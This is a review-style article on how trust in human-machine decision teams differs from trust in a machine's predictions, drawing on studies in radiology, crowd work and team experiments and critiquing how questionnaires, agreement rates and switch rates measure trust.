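# Trust in Human-Machine Teams and Trust in Machine Predictions: How the Two Differ and How They Are Measured

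## Trust, reliance and the parties to a machine-supported decision

In decision support, a machine gives a prediction or recommendation and a person makes or confirms the decision. Lenders use it to screen loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and hospitals to interpret scans. The machine is often a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns a case to a category such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A person and a machine that produce a decision together form a human-machine team, which some researchers call a joint system or hybrid decision support.

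Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that marks a spot on the lung in a chest scan as a probable tumour. A doctor looks at the scan and the mark and decides whether to order a biopsy, and the patient bears the consequences. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, covers software of this kind, which directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may show an abnormality and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. The doctor, the patient and the regulator can all ask whether to trust "it", but they may mean different things by the question.

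### Trust and trustworthiness

Most research on the subject uses one of two definitions of trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. The older definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", where the first party expects the other to do something important to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other.

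An attitude comes before a willingness in the sequence that leads to an action. Lee and See describe this sequence using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the doctor believes that the classifier has done well on past lung scans, comes to expect that it will help her with this one, intends to take its mark into account, and orders the biopsy. Lee and See define trust as the attitude. The willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is closer to the intention, since it includes a readiness to take a risk. Both definitions require something to be at stake. If a perfect laboratory test settled every case immediately and for free, the doctor could use the test, and her opinion of the classifier would hardly matter.

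Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to trust in a party that appears to act with volition, a condition that a classifier may not meet. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report a philosophical argument that goes further. It holds that trust requires good will or a sense of obligation from the trusted party, and that machines have neither, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that how people treat machines is a separate question. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This reply does not refute the philosophical argument, but it is enough for anyone who wants to know what people mean when they rate their trust.

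Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a classifier that works well on lung scans may be useless on liver scans. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, so a brilliant doctor may care little for her patients.

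A classifier has some degree of ability, but it has no intentions toward the patient. Lee and See therefore describe automation by its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose replaces benevolence, so any good will is the designers'. People's trust depends on their impression of a system, which can be wrong. As Everett and colleagues point out, a safe and reliable system can look dubious, and one that is neither can look impressive.

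### Reliance and calibrated trust

Reliance is the behaviour of following, accepting or keeping an output. The doctor relies on the classifier when she orders the biopsy because of the mark. Trust makes reliance more likely, but Lee and See list other influences. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because she has no time to engage it or finds that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also matter. A doctor who trusts the classifier but trusts her own judgement more will often overrule it.

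People also rely on people and machines they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Doctors might likewise comply without trust if their hospital demanded a written reason for every mark they dismissed. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who build AI systems and seven who had received decisions made with them. One builder remarked that users may follow a recommendation because they "have no other solutions". Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural experiment, reported in a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of advice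 from conversational AI, treats perceptions and decisions separately because a decision can change without a change in the person's opinion of the adviser.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the trusted person or machine performs. Lee and See picture calibrated trust as the diagonal on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust falls above the line and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls below it and can lead to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to notice a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. To illustrate disuse, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

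The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on reliance in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The ratings alone can't confirm the obvious explanation, overtrust, because an unsure radiologist might well follow a suggestion that she only half believed.

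### The object of trust

The classifier is only one of the things a person in the hospital might trust. The object of trust is whatever a rating is about, and Mayer and colleagues warned that authors who fail to name both the trusting party and the object tend to switch from one referent to another. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) propose that a human, an artificial agent or a team can each trust and be trusted. This gives nine possible pairings, some of them contentious. For example, an AI agent that keeps an estimate of its human partner's reliability and acts on it would count as an agent trusting a human, though some researchers deny that this is trust.

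For decision support, the trust relationships that matter most are those in which a human does the trusting. That human may trust the machine or its predictions (machine trust), the person who decides, or the human-machine team as a whole (team trust). Organisational psychologists use "team trust" differently, to mean team members' shared belief that they can rely on one another. This trust between members can differ from trust in the team. For example, a patient may trust a surgical team whose members do not trust one another.

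Whether a doctor and a classifier count as a team is debatable. Tielman and colleagues require at least one human and one AI agent with a shared goal, distinct roles and some interdependence, and their example of a two-party team is a medical professional working with an image classifier. But they note that if people see the machine only as a tool, their trust in it may depend on performance alone. A doctor could reasonably see the classifier that way, in which case the word "team" in a questionnaire may suggest more partnership than there is.

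People can also trust a whole for different reasons than they trust one of its parts. Lee and See cite workplace research by Tan and Tan in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, whereas trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and just it seemed. An employee can therefore trust a supervisor but not the organisation, or the reverse, without being inconsistent.

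### Who gives the rating

A rating also depends on the rater's relation to the decision. The user makes the decision with the machine; in the hospital example, this is the doctor. The affected person is the one the decision is about, here the patient. An outside judge is anyone else who receives or assesses the team's output, such as the surgeon who gets the report, a regulator, or a member of the public who reads about the case in a survey.

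Suppose the classifier marks two spots, and the doctor dismisses one as a blood vessel and orders a biopsy of the other. Asked "do you trust it?", she may say no if "it" is the classifier, because it often marks vessels, and yes if "it" is the finished report, because she took the vessel out. Unlike the patient, she is partly rating herself when she answers about the report. The patient has probably not seen the classifier's output and may take "it" to mean the doctor or the hospital. For software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, the regulator, the FDA, wants evidence that the device improves the performance of the people who read the images, which means comparing clinicians' performance with and without it.

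Most research has asked users about trust, rather than the people affected by decisions. The affected people whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed drew some of these distinctions unprompted. One said, "There is trust in the system and trust in those who use the system." Another, who had applied for a job, said, "I don't trust mixing humans and machines." This person explained that one knows what to expect from a machine alone, but when both are involved, nobody has defined the users' role or whose view takes priority. Someone with this view would trust the team less than the machine alone. The view is coherent, but seven interviewees, five of them job applicants, are too few to show how common it is.

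### Concurrent and sequential workflows

How the person and the machine work as a team depends on when the person sees the machine's output. In a concurrent workflow, the doctor sees the scan and the software's mark together. In a sequential workflow, she reads the scan and makes a provisional judgement before she sees the mark, and may then revise it. Radiologists call the software a "concurrent reader" in the first case and a "second reader" in the second, and the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, defines the terms this way.

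Psychologists call the sequential form the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction about a person from a profile, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then gave their final answer. The change between their two answers measures reliance. Reliance can't be measured this way with a concurrent display, because nobody knows what the person would have decided alone. Some researchers also expect the sequential order to produce better decisions. *Thinking Twice* (2026), which compares the two orders on brain teasers, starts from the idea that people who have already reflected on a problem can more easily notice a conflict between their answer and the AI's.

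Both workflows appear in research on lung scans. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies, most of which used the software as a second reader. Sensitivity, the share of real nodules that a reader finds, was 1.39 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). The studies differed greatly. Four of the five that counted false alarms recorded more with AI.

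In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two workflows. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates immediately (the concurrent group), and eight saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis (the sequential group). Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the concurrent group and 89% in the sequential group. The difference looks small partly because only about 7% of the findings were present. When the AI flagged a finding, the concurrent readers reported it 71% of the time and the sequential readers 65%. The concurrent readers followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

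The sequential readers barely used the advice, changing 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, and they rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. A questionnaire might describe both groups as radiologists with AI support, although the machine influenced one group's decisions much more than the other's.

In a third possible order, the AI reads first and a radiologist checks its opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists in the checking role were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI as when it came from a human colleague.

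In the veterinary study, the AI alone was right on 94% of findings, and the radiologists with its help were right on 91% and 90%. These scores are less impressive than they look, since a reader who answered "absent" every time would have scored about 93%. Still, the assisted readers raised more false alarms than the AI and missed about as many real findings, so the team showed no clear gain over the machine. Yet when people rate a machine and a human-machine team on the same scale, they often rate the team higher, which makes the trust gap (the team rating minus the machine rating) positive. The team's decision depends partly on the machine's output, so a patient who doubts the classifier would seem to have a reason to doubt a biopsy that the doctor ordered because of the classifier's mark. How, then, can people trust the team more than the machine whose output it uses?

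## Trust in the machine's predictions and how it is measured

Any error in the machine rating carries over into the trust gap. Researchers measure trust in machines with ratings, questionnaires, and counts of what people do after they see the output. They also differ in what they mean by "the machine", which can be one prediction, one classifier's work over many cases, or AI in general.

### One prediction, one classifier and AI in general

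Suppose the classifier was right on 94 of the last 100 lung scans the doctor read with it. Today's patient moved during the scan, and the classifier has marked a blurred spot that looks to her like a blood vessel. She might rate her trust in the mark at 2 out of 10 and her trust in the classifier at 8. She might rate her trust in AI in general at 4, because she has seen chatbots invent medical references. These ratings are consistent because a classifier with a good record still makes some bad predictions, and she has a reason to think this is one of them.

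Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that trust in single predictions and trust in a model can respond to different information. Crowd workers judged whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In each of 40 cases, a worker gave a first answer and then saw a model's prediction with a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction is right. The worker then gave a final answer and stated how likely the prediction was to be correct. Workers also reported how much they trusted the model. The confidence scores affected workers' belief in the predictions but had no reliable effect on their reported trust in the model or on how often they followed it. The accuracy figure they read at the start and the accuracy they observed themselves each affected all three measures.

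Knowing how often a model is right across many cases can also change how people treat a single prediction. In *Why not both?* (2023), when participants doubted their own answer and the model was confident, they switched to the model's answer in 60% of trials. Participants who also knew that the model was right 91% of the time when it gave that answer switched in 89% of trials.

General trust in AI is further removed from trust in a particular classifier. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, measured general trust with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". Their 270 participants then read about one system (a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app) and rated their trust in it. People who generally trusted machines gave consistently higher ratings only when the system performed well. A hospital that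 surveyed its doctors about "AI" would therefore learn little about how they see a classifier that has started to make mistakes.

### Ratings and questionnaires

Only ratings of individual predictions can show whether people trust the right ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, argue that trusting the right predictions is the proper goal, since a person who trusts every prediction a little more also trusts the wrong ones more. But these ratings can be hard to separate from self-confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin asked for them after the final answer, and told workers who had agreed with the model that the question was equivalent to asking how likely their own answer was to be right. With only two possible answers, that is logically correct, but it means that a worker who was confident in her answer would have rated a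 matching prediction highly, whatever she thought of the model.

With a running rating, the person updates an overall rating of the classifier after every case, so a researcher can see trust build up, or fall after an error. However, each rating depends on earlier ones, because someone who just gave 70 will probably start from 70 and adjust. Fifty ratings from one person therefore contain much less information than one rating each from fifty people. Long questionnaires are impractical after every case, so McGrath and colleagues cut a standard 12-item questionnaire to three statements about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further experiments, the short version distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy systems, as the full one did.

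Researchers usually give the full questionnaire after the task. Several items together give a steadier score than one, but the score still reflects a single overall judgment made from memory. It can't show which predictions the person trusted, and anything that happened during the task may influence it, including how well the person did.

The most widely used questionnaire of this kind is the one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 and McGrath and colleagues later shortened. It has seven positive statements, such as "The system is reliable", and five negative ones, such as "The system is deceptive", and people rate each from 1 to 7. In the original data, trust and distrust had an almost perfect negative correlation, between −.95 and −.96. Jian and colleagues concluded that the items measured a single dimension, with trust at one end and distrust at the other. Many later researchers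 have therefore reversed the scores on the negative items and averaged all twelve.

A large test contradicted that conclusion. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot said the sky was brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video. The researchers then used factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers vary together as they would if a single attitude produced them all.

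The single-factor model fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index was .887, where .95 or more counts as good, and its RMSEA, a measure of error that should stay below .06, was .157. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust, which left out two weak items, fitted clearly better. Its comparative fit index was .961 and its RMSEA was .110, which is still too high. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the trust items and the distrust items separately and never to combine them.

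A combined score can hide whether someone has mixed views of the classifier or no opinion at all. A doctor who has used the classifier for years and knows it well might trust it on nodules but distrust it on blood vessels, and so average 6 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items. A new colleague who doesn't know the classifier and has no opinion of it yet might average 2 and 1. With the distrust items reversed, their combined scores are nearly identical, at about 4.3 and 4.1.

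The second factor may have appeared because people sometimes misread or skim negative statements, which can make those items cluster for reasons unrelated to distrust. Both research teams acknowledge this possibility. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they judged the questionnaire fit for measuring trust in AI because answers to its items were highly consistent with one another. Under either explanation, separate scores for the two factors are safer, since anyone can still combine them later.

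Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They made a similar change, to "AI", but then tested the modified questionnaire, which most researchers don't do. Their evidence therefore covers the "AI" wording, for people who watched videos of chatbots and cars. A researcher who writes "classifier" instead can't assume that the items are still valid. "The classifier has integrity" is an odd statement for radiologists to rate, and they may interpret it in different ways. The new version needs its own factor analysis or, if the sample is too small for one, open data that others can pool. Changing the wording to "team" calls for even more caution.

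### Agreement and switching

Other researchers measure behavior. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the machine's. The switch rate is usually the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer, so it requires a sequential workflow, in which the person answers before and after seeing the machine's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight used the agreement rate and eight used the switch rate. Neither measure uses the correct answer, so both work when nobody knows it, but neither can show whether the person was right to follow the machine. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, applies the logic of the switch rate to a decision about whether to approve a budget.

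Another weakness of the agreement rate is that it counts every case in which the person would have given the machine's answer anyway. In the invented cases below, two doctors each read five scans, see the classifier's answer and give a final reading. Doctor A has decided to ignore the classifier, while Doctor B gives it some weight.

| Scan | Classifier | Doctor A, first → final | Doctor B, first → final |
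|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tumour | tumour → tumour | clear → tumour |
| 2 | clear | clear → clear | tumour → clear |
| 3 | clear | clear → clear | clear → clear |
| 4 | tumour | tumour → tumour | clear → clear |
| 5 | clear | tumour → tumour | tumour → tumour |
| **Agreement rate** | | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| **Switch rate** | | 0 of 1 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Doctor A has the higher agreement rate, although the classifier had no effect on her. Let *m* be the match rate, the share of cases in which the person's first answer is already the machine's, and let *s* be the switch rate. If nobody abandons an answer that the machine shares, the agreement rate is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. This is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for Doctor A and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for Doctor B. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the AI on most findings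 but hardly ever changed their own.

The switch rate excludes scans where the doctor and the machine agreed from the start, but this leaves Doctor A's 0% resting on a single scan. Switching, like other forms of reliance, also depends on self-confidence. Definitions of the measure vary as well. Raees and Papangelis describe it as the share of all decisions that people change, which would give Doctor B 40% instead of 50%. Under that definition, people who initially disagree with the machine more often have more opportunities to raise their score.

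The two measures can give opposite results. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) compares a group set up to trust an automated car too much with a group set up to trust it too little. The overtrusting group agreed with the car more (p = .006), but the undertrusting group switched more (p = .003). A researcher who recorded only the switch rate might conclude that the undertrusting group trusted the car more.

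Agreement with a model can also cause people to trust it. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) built models that agreed with most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of 20 speed-dating cases that people felt sure about. Participants received no feedback on who was right, and the level of agreement significantly affected how much they relied on the model in the next ten cases. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy before those ten cases, and their reliance then depended mostly on that figure. But *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that agreement with an adviser influenced trust even when people had feedback on every trial. So Doctor A might come to trust the classifier because it keeps agreeing with her, even in cases where both are wrong.

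One way to avoid the problem of matches is to hide the prediction. In half of the conditions in their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues had participants decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its answer. The 72 participants were guessing whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and they gained or lost a few cents on each guess. Participants who can't see the AI's answer can't delegate just because it agrees with theirs, so Zhang and colleagues call this a stricter test of trust. Its weakness is that with most decision support, people see the prediction before they decide, as a doctor sees the mark before she decides what to do about it.

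### Reported trust compared with behaviour

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) collected a questionnaire score, agreement rates and switch rates in one experiment. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. The workflow was concurrent for 152 participants and sequential for the other 146. Nobody learned how well they had done until the end.

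Reported trust averaged 3.22 on a five-point scale. Participants agreed with the AI in 73.3% of cases, and those in the sequential group switched in 34.7% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Reported trust correlated at .25 with both the agreement rate (95% confidence interval .14 to .35) and the switch rate (.09 to .39), so differences in reported trust account for about 6% of the differences in each behaviour. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct and need to be measured separately.

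The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than .25. By the formula above, a typical participant in the sequential group initially disagreed with the AI on only about six students. A switch rate based on so few decisions is noisy, which lowers its correlation with other measures. The two behavioural rates correlated much more strongly with each other, at .70, partly because every switch also counts as an agreement.

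Much of the agreement between participants and the AI required no trust. Participants in the sequential group were right 67% of the time before they saw the prediction, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Two sources with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree by coincidence about 58% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

The agreement rate also did not show how people treated the AI's errors. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed standard for how often people should accept a machine's suggestions. Under one proposal, reliance is excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. These participants met that standard exactly, since they accepted 73.3% of the predictions of a system that was right 73.3% of the time. But their final accuracy was also 73%. With two possible answers, final accuracy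 can equal the agreement rate only if people accept half of the wrong predictions, so these participants must have accepted about half of the AI's errors.

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer (the sequential group) accepted significantly more wrong predictions than those who saw it immediately (the concurrent group) (p = .001). They did not report more trust overall, though this depended on whether the predictions came with explanations. Reported trust averaged 3.34 in the sequential group and 3.09 in the concurrent group with explanations, and 3.20 and 3.25 without them. People who knew little about universities reported less trust but relied on the AI as much as everyone else. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar mismatch among clinicians, who may say they are sceptical of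 AI advice but follow it anyway.

The result on wrong predictions conflicts with the veterinary experiment, in which the concurrent readers followed the AI more. The veterinarians were specialists reading real X-rays, while these participants were members of the public judging students they would never meet, so both results may be correct. They suggest that asking for a first answer, which researchers must do to calculate a switch rate, can change how much people rely on the machine. Because behaviour and reported trust are so loosely related, researchers should not compute a trust gap from a questionnaire about the team and an agreement rate for the machine.

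### A machine rating next to a team score

People rating a machine may not separate it from the team, even when the same type of rating is used throughout. This is a serious possibility in an experiment by Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. The experiment had two rounds, each with eight engineers and scientists from HRL Laboratories, a research company. Each participant sorted 50 images into categories such as "cat" and "ship" with one classifier, and another 50 with a second. Both classifiers were 80% accurate.

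The classifiers differed in how they estimated their own reliability. One used the probability that its network assigned to the chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used an additional network trained to predict whether the label was correct, and its estimates separated right labels from wrong ones much better. For each image, an on-screen message either requested or declined help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over and type in a label.

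In the first round, participants reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with the better self-assessment (Cohen's d = 1.93, a difference of almost two standard deviations). With that classifier, they took over less often when the machine was right (4.1 times in 50 images, against 9.37) and let fewer of its errors through (2.37 against 4.75). The team labelled 95% of images correctly, compared with 90% with the other classifier. In the second round, which used a different method to decide when to request help, the difference in trust was about 52%, and reliance and team performance again improved significantly. The direction of these results is more certain than their size, because groups of eight give imprecise estimates and all sixteen participants had experience with AI.

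Both classifiers labeled the same share of images correctly, so accuracy can't explain the difference in trust. The intended explanation is the self-assessment. But the screen also showed a team performance score, which was updated after every image and appeared just before participants rated their trust in the classifier. The score was a running average in which an image counted for 100 points if the participant took over when the machine was wrong or left it alone when it was right, and zero otherwise. Based on the counts of needless takeovers and missed errors, the score would have ended at about 87 with the classifier that had the better self-assessment and about 72 with the other.

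So each participant saw a much better number beside one classifier than beside the other, and then rated the classifier. The question was about the machine, but the most prominent number on the screen was the team's score, which depended partly on the participant's own behaviour. If she took over an image that the machine would have labelled correctly, the team scored zero even when her own label was right. An overcautious participant could therefore lower the score herself and then blame the classifier. Participants also saw their previous ratings and their average so far, which could have made an early impression last the whole session.

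There is still a good case that the ratings were about the machine. A classifier that requests help at the right moments is better to work with, even if its labels are no more accurate. Participants could see this directly, because the label and the confidence estimate appeared on screen for every image. In a questionnaire after each session, they also rated the classifiers differently on an item that Warmsley and colleagues take as evidence that self-assessment drove the difference in trust. But participants filled in that questionnaire after seeing 50 team scores, so the scores may have influenced their answers. The researchers had also borrowed the questionnaire and changed "decision aid" to "classifier" in it.

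The team's results could well have influenced the machine ratings, and we can't tell from the design by how much. Warmsley and colleagues could have tested for this by hiding the score from half of the participants. If the difference in trust had stayed the same without the score, the score could not have been the cause. They could also have asked participants to rate the team separately after each image. If the two ratings had risen and fallen together, participants might not have been distinguishing the classifier from the team.

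## Trust in the human-machine team and how it is measured

People can rate a team separately from its machine only if they know what the team is and what they are trusting it to do. Lee and See's definition of trust can be adapted to define team trust as the attitude that the decisions a person and a machine reach together, in a particular workflow, will help achieve the rater's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the rater has something to lose. In the hospital, those decisions are the doctor's final readings after she has seen the classifier's marks. The marks are the machine's work, and the readings she would have made without them are her own.

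The workflow is part of the definition because the doctor's decisions can depend on whether she reads the scan before or after seeing the marks. If a hospital changed that order, it would have a different team to trust, even with the same doctor and classifier.

### Three doctors and one classifier

Suppose the classifier labels each scan "tumour" or "clear" and is right on 94 scans out of 100. If a doctor always confirms its label, her final readings are also right 94 times out of 100, so the patient's trust in the diagnosis can rest only on the classifier. The patient may still value the doctor signing the report, explaining it and answering for mistakes.

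A run of confirmations does not prove that a doctor works this way, because a careful doctor would also confirm ten readings in a row if all ten were right. The two doctors would respond differently to an error, but with this classifier an observer would wait about 17 scans, on average, to see one.

A second doctor never looks at the classifier's output, so the hospital could switch the software off without changing any of her diagnoses. A patient who trusts this doctor's "AI-supported" readings is therefore trusting only the doctor.

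The third doctor overrules the classifier on one scan in ten. Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy, *o* the share of scans on which she overrules it, and *q* the share of those overrulings that correct an error. Each scan has only two possible readings, so every overruling either corrects an error or creates one. The team's accuracy is therefore *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1), and she improves on the classifier only if more than half of her overrulings are correct. If her ten overrulings include all six of the classifier's errors, *q* is 0.6 and the team is right on 96 of 100 scans. If she overrules at random, *q* is 0.06 and the team is right on about 85.

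When a doctor reads scans with a classifier, the patient is trusting the team. The patient could know exactly how good the doctor and the classifier each are alone and still not know how good their joint readings are, because that also depends on how well the doctor chooses when to overrule the classifier.

Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, propose a stricter test. They define "teamness" as the extent to which people and AI, by interacting, produce results that nobody can divide into a human part and an AI part. The first two doctors have no teamness with the classifier. The third has some, since Cohen and colleagues treat teamness as a matter of degree. An auditor could divide her hundred final readings into ninety that are the classifier's and ten that are her own, but she chose those ten by comparing the scan with the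 mark, and that choice can't be attributed to either her or the classifier alone. They would have more teamness if a mark made her look again at one part of the lung and she then found a second spot that the classifier had missed.

### What team trust is mistaken for

*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) uses "team trust" for both trust between members ("We trust one another") and trust in the team ("I trust the team").

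Ulfert and colleagues propose that members of a mixed team form trust towards each individual, each pair and the team as a whole, and they illustrate this with a team of two humans and two AI agents. In a team of one doctor and one classifier, the pair is the whole team. An ordinary classifier has no attitude towards the doctor, so the only trust between members is her trust in the classifier, which is machine trust. A researcher who measured trust between members in this team, called it team trust and subtracted machine trust would be subtracting machine trust from itself.

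Ulfert and colleagues found little research on trust in the whole team. Their search of psychology and computer science databases, covering 2000 to 2021, returned 186 articles, of which four met their criteria. Two of the four were theoretical and two were experiments. People rated their trust in the team in only one of the experiments; in the other, they rated their trust in another team member.

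A third usage, in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* by Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, is a team's trust in its AI member, which may vary from one human member to the next. Three radiologists who share a classifier might rate their trust in it 6, 6 and 6 out of 10, or 2, 6 and 10. The average is the same, but Nols and colleagues expect the second group to have more trouble agreeing on whether to follow the classifier. They offer no data on this, and the ratings would in any case measure trust in the machine.

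Trust in a human-machine team differs from confidence in one of its final decisions, just as trust in a classifier differs from trust in one of its marks. A patient may trust the doctor and the classifier over the long run and still doubt today's reading, so the question "How sure are you that this diagnosis is right?" does not measure team trust.

People can be satisfied with the collaboration even when their trust in the team is low. A doctor may enjoy working with software that fills in half of the report and gets her home an hour earlier, even if she suspects that her readings have become careless. Conversely, she may resent a classifier that keeps making her look again, but trust her readings more because of it.

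People can misjudge how accurate a team is, so researchers can't infer trust in the team from its measured accuracy. They have to ask people how much they trust the team, then use the accuracy to judge whether that trust is calibrated. If a hospital found that its doctors were right on 96% of scans with the classifier, it still wouldn't know whether patients trusted the doctors using it.

### Asking about the AI member and about the team

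Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, asked people about their trust in both a team member and the team. In their first experiment, 247 pairs of students, each with a designer and a software developer, planned a fitness app by text chat, first for one group of customers and then for another. Each student had information the other lacked, so they had to share it to choose the right features. In some pairs, the designer believed the developer was an AI. The developer was always another student, because the chatbots of the time could not hold such a conversation. All the developers practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot, such as sticking to the facts, so the pairs differed mainly in what the designer believed.

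The questions about the team had "my team" as their subject. The questions about the member included "My team member shows a great deal of integrity". Other questions about the member measured cognitive trust, which is based on the member's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is based on emotional ties. Designers who believed they were working with an AI reported less cognitive trust in their partner than the other designers did (3.95 against 4.25 on a five-point scale, p < .005), but their affective trust was not significantly lower.

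Average trust in the team was 3.80 with a supposed AI teammate and 4.00 with a human one. Georganta and Ulfert report this difference as not significant (p = .061) but mark the same comparison as significant in their table of correlations, so the result is best treated as undecided.

A gap between trust in the team and trust in the partner is meaningful only if both ratings come from the same question, asked once about the team and once about the partner. For the designers who thought their partner was an AI, none of the questions about the partner matches the questions about the team, so the sign of the gap depends on which partner questions one uses. Subtracting cognitive trust in the partner from trust in the team gives 3.80 − 3.95 = −0.15, but subtracting affective trust gives 3.80 − 3.40 = +0.40.

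The students who played the AI reported less trust in their human partners than the developers who played humans did (3.57 against 3.85, p < .01). Distrust of machines can't explain this difference, because the students knew their partners were people. Perhaps playing a machine, or being treated as one, makes a partnership feel more distant. That distance could also account for some of the designers' lower trust in the "AI".

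The second experiment had 106 teams of three. It added a marketing expert, and in some teams the developer was again supposedly an AI. This time trust in the team was about the same with and without an AI (r = −.04, 95% confidence interval −.23 to .15). Georganta and Ulfert suggest that an AI may matter less when the team includes more humans. But cognitive trust in the developer hardly differed either (3.93 against 3.95), so there was little distrust of the AI that could have affected the team rating.

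Trust in the partner and trust in the team correlated at .82 in the pairs and .42 in the teams of three. Part of the drop comes from timing, since the researchers took both ratings at the same time in the first experiment but took the team rating later in the second. The rest may occur because a person in a pair who leaves herself out when she thinks about "my team" is thinking only about her partner.

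The second experiment also gives reason to doubt that team trust is a belief the members share. Georganta and Ulfert averaged the marketing expert's and the designer's ratings to get one score per team. The two usually gave similar ratings, but so did people from different teams. Team membership explained only about 11% of the variation in ratings, which was not significantly more than zero (p = .139).

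Trust in the team was nearly unrelated to the team's performance. The correlation was .10 in the first experiment and .06 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Performance varied little between teams, which limits how strong any correlation could be, and the researchers scored the decisions only at the end. Still, performance would have been a poor measure of trust in these experiments.

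These experiments are quite different from decision support. The "AI" was a colleague with its own expertise, and the team scale includes the item "My team is usually considerate of one another's feelings", which a radiologist could not sensibly answer about herself and a classifier. Although the item is about "my team", it is also closer to trust between members than to trust in the team's decisions.

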